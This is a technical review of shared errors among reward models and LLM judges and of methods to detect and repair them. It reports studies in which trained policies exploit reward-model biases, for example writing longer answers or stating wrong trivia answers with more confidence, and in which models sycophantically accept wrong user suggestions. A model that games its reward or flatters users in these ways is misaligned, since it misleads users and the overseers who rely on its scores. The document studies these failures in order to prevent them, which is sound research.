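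Asking a judge about each criterion separately reduces halo. When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper judges about one competency per call, the median correlation between remainders fell from 0.31 to 0.16. However, asking separately doesn't make a judge's remaining errors independent of other judges' errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested both ways of asking, and different judges made similar errors in both. On a sample of HelpSteer2 responses judged one criterion at a time, four judges agreed with one another at 0.66 but with the human ratings at only 0.31, on a scale like the one in the HelpSteer2 table. Noise in the human ratings could account for part of that gap.

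Changing the judge considerably changes the results of training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 0.296 to 0.339, against 0.257 before training. In a smaller test, training with four of the judges produced much longer answers, averaging 3,016 to 4,742 characters, compared with 1,610 before training. Evidently the judges' preferences differed, but the policy could earn credit from all four by writing more.

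Averaging two judges' scores gave a benchmark score of 0.307, worse than the 0.338 from using the better judge alone. Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses with the largest disagreement between the judges raised the score to 0.347, and the best variant, which also gave more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364. GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark and seems to have been one of the two training judges in that variant, so some of the gain could come from an error common to training and evaluation. On graduate-level science questions with known answers, the best variant scored 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge.

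In all these training runs, each judge scored the whole rubric. A more direct test would give different criteria to different judges, keep the rubric and the policy fixed, and measure quality with exact answers. If quality then took longer to decline, the single scorer would have been a large part of the problem. If it declined just as early, the criteria or the judges' shared biases would be the more likely cause.

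## Whether shared errors can be detected and removed

A developer who suspects that several reward models share an error has to find it, then remove it without creating another. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the models' scores can establish how much error the models share without outside evidence or extra assumptions.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

In the proof, each score is the sum of target quality, a prompt offset and an error. Let h be any function that gives each response a number and averages zero over the responses to a prompt. Adding h to the quality of every response and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores, and all the differences between models, the same. But it changes the shared error and may change which response is best.

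In an invented example, three reward models score two answers:

| Answer | Three scores | Quality if the models are right | Quality if they share an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flattering | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2 | 1 |

Here h is +1 for the plain answer and −1 for the flattering one. The models agree closely in both cases, but in the second they all score the worse answer higher.

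Disagreement, meaning the variance among the models' scores, measures only separate error. If c is the shared error and u is one model's separate error, the average error of J models has variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on c.

The table compares two ensembles of five models, each with a total error variance of 1 per model.

| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Disagreement | Variance of the average error |
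|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Mostly separate error | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The ensemble with nine times the disagreement has less than a third of the error variance. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when one model scores every answer to a prompt lower by the same amount.

Disagreement between judges still helps catch errors they don't share. *Judging the Judges* improved training by ignoring the responses on which two judges disagreed most. But this filter keeps any response that both judges overrate equally.

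Researchers had also hoped that disagreement between reward models would show which examples most needed human labels. As Afrin and Shihab recount, Gleave and Irving tested this in 2022 with ensembles of language reward models and found that choosing examples by the ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed the weak link between uncertainty and error partly to fine-tuning every member from the same language model.

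Afrin and Shihab's own trial of a related idea was too small to settle the question. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on preference pairs labelled by an ensemble, choosing prompts either at random or for high disagreement. In three paired runs, choosing for high disagreement gave higher scores from a held-out judge than random choice did, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069.

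Assumptions about how errors arise can take the place of outside evidence. CARE, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues, assumes a particular structure for quality and shared confounders, then estimates quality from the scores alone. When Afrin and Shihab used it to choose among 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, it picked a correct one for 9.2% of problems, compared with 10.0% for the plain mean, a difference well within the margin of error.

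### Measuring errors against an anchor

Without such assumptions, a developer needs an outside measure of quality, or anchor. An exact checker is the best kind, but for open-ended text the anchor is usually another learned model. Its mistakes look like an error the reward models share, because they enter every model's measured error. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the anchor adds its full variance to the measured variance of the reward models' average error and leaves the disagreement among them unchanged.

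Two anchors can correct for this. Let e be the ensemble's average error on a response, and let a₁ and a₂ be the anchors' errors, all averaging zero. The measured errors are e − a₁ and e − a₂. Writing E for an average over responses,

E[(e − a₁)(e − a₂)] = E[e²] − E[e·a₁] − E[e·a₂] + E[a₁·a₂]

If the three errors are uncorrelated, the last three terms are zero and only the true error variance remains. Afrin and Shihab simulated 200,000 errors with a true variance of 0.625. A single anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while two such anchors gave 0.623.

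The correction fails if the anchors share the ensemble's error. Suppose the ensemble and both anchors overrate flattery by the same amount. That amount cancels out of both e − a₁ and e − a₂, so the estimate omits it. Using two more reward models trained on similar preferences as anchors could therefore make an ensemble look free of an error they all share.

Real anchors can also disagree about which responses are good. Afrin and Shihab tried Llama and Mistral models as anchors, and the two models' scores were negatively correlated on open-ended prompts. On mathematics problems with at least one correct answer among eight responses, one anchor ranked a correct answer first 73% of the time and the other 66%. No such check was available for the open-ended prompts, where the estimated quality lost by not selecting the best response was 4.0 with one anchor and 7.3 with the other. The choice of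 anchor therefore matters a lot, but these results don't test the two-anchor correction, which Afrin and Shihab have confirmed only in simulation.

A reliable upper limit on the error also takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab got a typical estimate of 0.017 for the error variance from 80 pairs of mathematics solutions, with exact answers as one anchor and a reward model as the other. Allowing for sampling error added about 0.61, which made the limit useless. They calculate that they would need roughly 100,000 pairs to shrink the allowance to the size of the estimate.

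### When a repair moves the bias

If a developer corrects a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, in every reward model, the policy may then exploit a different bias that is correlated with length. *Reward Bias Substitution*, a paper by Max Lamparth and four colleagues, names this problem and proves that audit data can't reliably reveal it.

A version of their proof uses a reward model whose score is length + confidence + quality, each with variance 1. The repair removes length from the score. If the three features are normally distributed and the KL penalty has a weight of 1, the repair changes the trained policy's average quality by minus the correlation between length and quality in the starting model's responses. It changes average confidence by minus the correlation between length and confidence. The same repair can therefore have four different results:

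| Length–quality correlation | Length–confidence correlation | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias grows |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 | Substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The correlations describe the starting model, but the audit data is a fixed set of responses from elsewhere. Every audit score is therefore the same in all four rows, even if someone supplies the true quality of each audit response.

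The proof shows that audit scores can miss these differences, but it doesn't show that the scores are worthless. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, which the paper cites, reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with their performance under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. If the audit responses come from the starting model, a developer can also reweight them by their scores to predict the effect of training. This prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model rarely produces. The paper also defines substitution broadly, as any change in another bias, including a reduction.

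The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against the Skywork Llama reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response. Each row of the table averages four runs.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Length (tokens) | Stated confidence | Accuracy on open trivia questions | Accuracy on a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
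| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and the multiple-choice exam would have called it a success. But the model gave more wrong answers to the trivia questions and stated them with more confidence. Its confidence also predicted less accurately whether it was right. The model had scored 56% on the trivia questions before any training, so the penalty, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the damage.

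The team interprets this as optimization moving from length to confidence. Confidence rose while accuracy fell, but the runs don't show that one caused the other. The rise was only four points and the fall was fifteen, so the penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way. Penalizing confidence as well, and checking whether accuracy recovers, would help separate the explanations.

A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. The team analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people who had asked Reddit users whether they were in the wrong and had been judged at fault. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a length penalty would tend to favour endorsement. When the team asked the models for a one-word verdict, the association with length was too small to be reliable.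 In the training runs, sycophancy did not clearly increase. When a user objected, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers without the penalty and 60% with the largest penalty.

### Two ways to remove length bias

Huang and colleagues published a correction that estimates how a reward model's scores vary with response length across many prompts and subtracts the trend. Fein and colleagues tested it on the five reward models they had examined for bias. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between score and length across all responses from 0.316 to 0.037.

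However, best-of-n chooses among responses to the same prompt, and there the correction often made matters worse. For example, suppose length doesn't affect scores within any prompt, but prompts that need longer answers get higher scores, so scores across all prompts rise by one point per 100 words. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, subtracting that trend lowers the longer one's score by one point for every extra 100 words, which creates a bias against length.

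Fein and colleagues' own method edits the reward model's internal representation of a response, a long list of numbers h from which the model calculates the score. For AlpacaEval, they drew 64 responses to each of 293 prompts, took the two longest and two shortest, and computed the average difference between the representations of long and short responses. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives a direction p. Before the model calculates a score, the method replaces h with

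h − (p·h)p

where p·h measures how far the representation extends along the length direction. The method needs no retraining.

The next table shows the average correlation between score and length among 64 responses to the same prompt. The trend column shows the correlation after the correction by Huang and colleagues, and the direction column shows it after the internal edit.

| Reward model | General prompts: original | Trend | Direction | Mathematics: original | Trend | Direction |
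|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |

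On general prompts, subtracting the trend increased the absolute length correlation in three of the four newer models. The internal edit reduced the average over all five models from 0.10 to 0.04.

On mathematics, the four newer models began with small correlations between score and length, some positive and some negative, which would largely cancel in an ensemble's average. Subtracting the trend left all four favouring longer answers on mathematics and shorter ones on general prompts. Some of these correlations may reflect real quality, but applying one correction to every model seems to have given them a shared length bias that they mostly lacked before.

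The effects on the chosen responses were smaller. Subtracting the trend lowered best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics by 3.6 percentage points for the Allen Institute model and changed it by less than a point for the others. The internal edit raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the old DeBERTa model accounted for essentially all of that gain. On general prompts, responses chosen after the edit beat those chosen before it 51–54% of the time for four models, but 46% for the Allen Institute model. This study and *Reward Bias Substitution* share three authors, who are comparing their own method with a rival here, so an outside replication would be useful.

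### Hedging and sycophancy

The internal edit worked well on hedging, one of the two clearest candidates for a shared error in Fein and colleagues' tests. They built a direction from answers with and without a hedge. Before the edit, hedging a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points; afterward, it changed accuracy by less than four points in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the edit did not measurably harm ordinary judgments. Fein and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained against the edited models would exploit some other bias instead.

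Sycophancy, the other candidate, was much harder to remove. On one group of reasoning questions, the edit reduced how often the larger Skywork Qwen model accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school mathematics, the edit made the Allen Institute model worse in both respects, raising its acceptance of wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowering its acceptance of helpful ones from 96.3% to 27.6%.

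The difference may lie in how the models represent the two biases. A linear classifier could tell long answers from short ones almost perfectly in four of the five models, and much less well after Fein and colleagues removed one direction from the representations. It could not reliably tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, so an edit that removes agreement as a whole also removes agreement with correct suggestions.

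### Guarding against errors without finding them

A developer can also leave the errors in place and train a policy that would still do well if those errors were as harmful as possible. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) do this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They assume only that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and train the policy to maximize the lowest true reward consistent with that assumption.

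If both rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting policy's behaviour, then

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × z

where z is everything about the true reward that is uncorrelated with the proxy. Nobody knows z, so the method assumes the z that does most harm. If the policy raises the average proxy reward by g, its guaranteed improvement in true reward is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

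The χ² divergence measures the total change in the policy's behaviour, and g² is the smallest change that could raise the proxy by g. The difference, χ² − g², determines how much harm z could do. With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 if χ² is 1, 0.2 if χ² is 2, and −0.4 if χ² is 5. The guarantee is therefore stronger for policies that raise the proxy without unnecessary changes in behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty has a similar form but does not subtract g².

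Shared error also limits how much an ensemble can reduce the penalty in this formula. The penalty's weight relative to the proxy gain is √(1 − r²)/r. If the proxy is the average of several reward models, quality has variance 1 and errors are unrelated to quality, this weight equals √v, the standard deviation of the average error. For five models with an error variance of 1 each, the weight is 0.45 if their errors are independent and 0.82 if ρ = 0.6. At ρ = 0.6, adding more models can't reduce the weight below about 0.77.

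The guarantee depends on r, but Afrin and Shihab's result implies that r can't be determined from the reward models' scores, because adding a shared error can lower r without changing any score. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return, which was r = 0.4 in their language-model experiment. This procedure needs no true rewards, but the value it selects isn't an estimate of the real correlation. The guarantee also fails for behaviour that the starting policy never produces. A language model gives almost any text some probability, but it is difficult to estimate how much training has changed the probability of a very rare text.

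In the language-model experiment, Liu and colleagues compared their robust method with an ensemble of reward models, using a 70-million-parameter model for the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one for the true reward. The ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy. It also had a lower worst-case return than the robust method, but that comparison favours the robust method, which maximizes worst-case return directly. Like the gold-model experiments, this one cannot detect errors that the proxy shares with the model used as the true reward. The two approaches could be combined, with an ensemble supplying a better proxy for the robust method.

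### What a sound test would include

The most important change to current practice is to test responses from policies trained against the reward models, before and after a repair. Best-of-n sampling can substitute for training and takes less compute. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting models from different families, because the same repair can help one and harm the other. It also surveys 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning and finds that none reported enough to establish that a repair had succeeded. Twelve reported better results from the optimized policy, but not whether other biases had changed.

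A test should therefore track several biases together. The paper suggests tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the spread of the scores. A repair that halves the spread leaves every ranking unchanged but affects training as much as doubling the KL penalty.

Judging the quality of the optimized responses requires an evaluator whose errors have a different source from the reward models' errors, because a judge trained on the same preferences, or given the same rubric, can reward the same mistakes. Exact answers are best where they exist. A developer could use them to compute each reward model's error on the optimized responses, then compare both the average error and ρ with their values before training. Checking ρ alone would miss a rise in the average error.

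For open-ended writing, the nearest equivalent would combine blind human comparisons with controlled edits, such as adding flattery to an answer without changing its facts. Human raters may like flattery too, so the edits are needed to catch a preference that the raters and the reward models share. Even then, a test that tracks only length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a shift to another bias, such as a preference for bold text.
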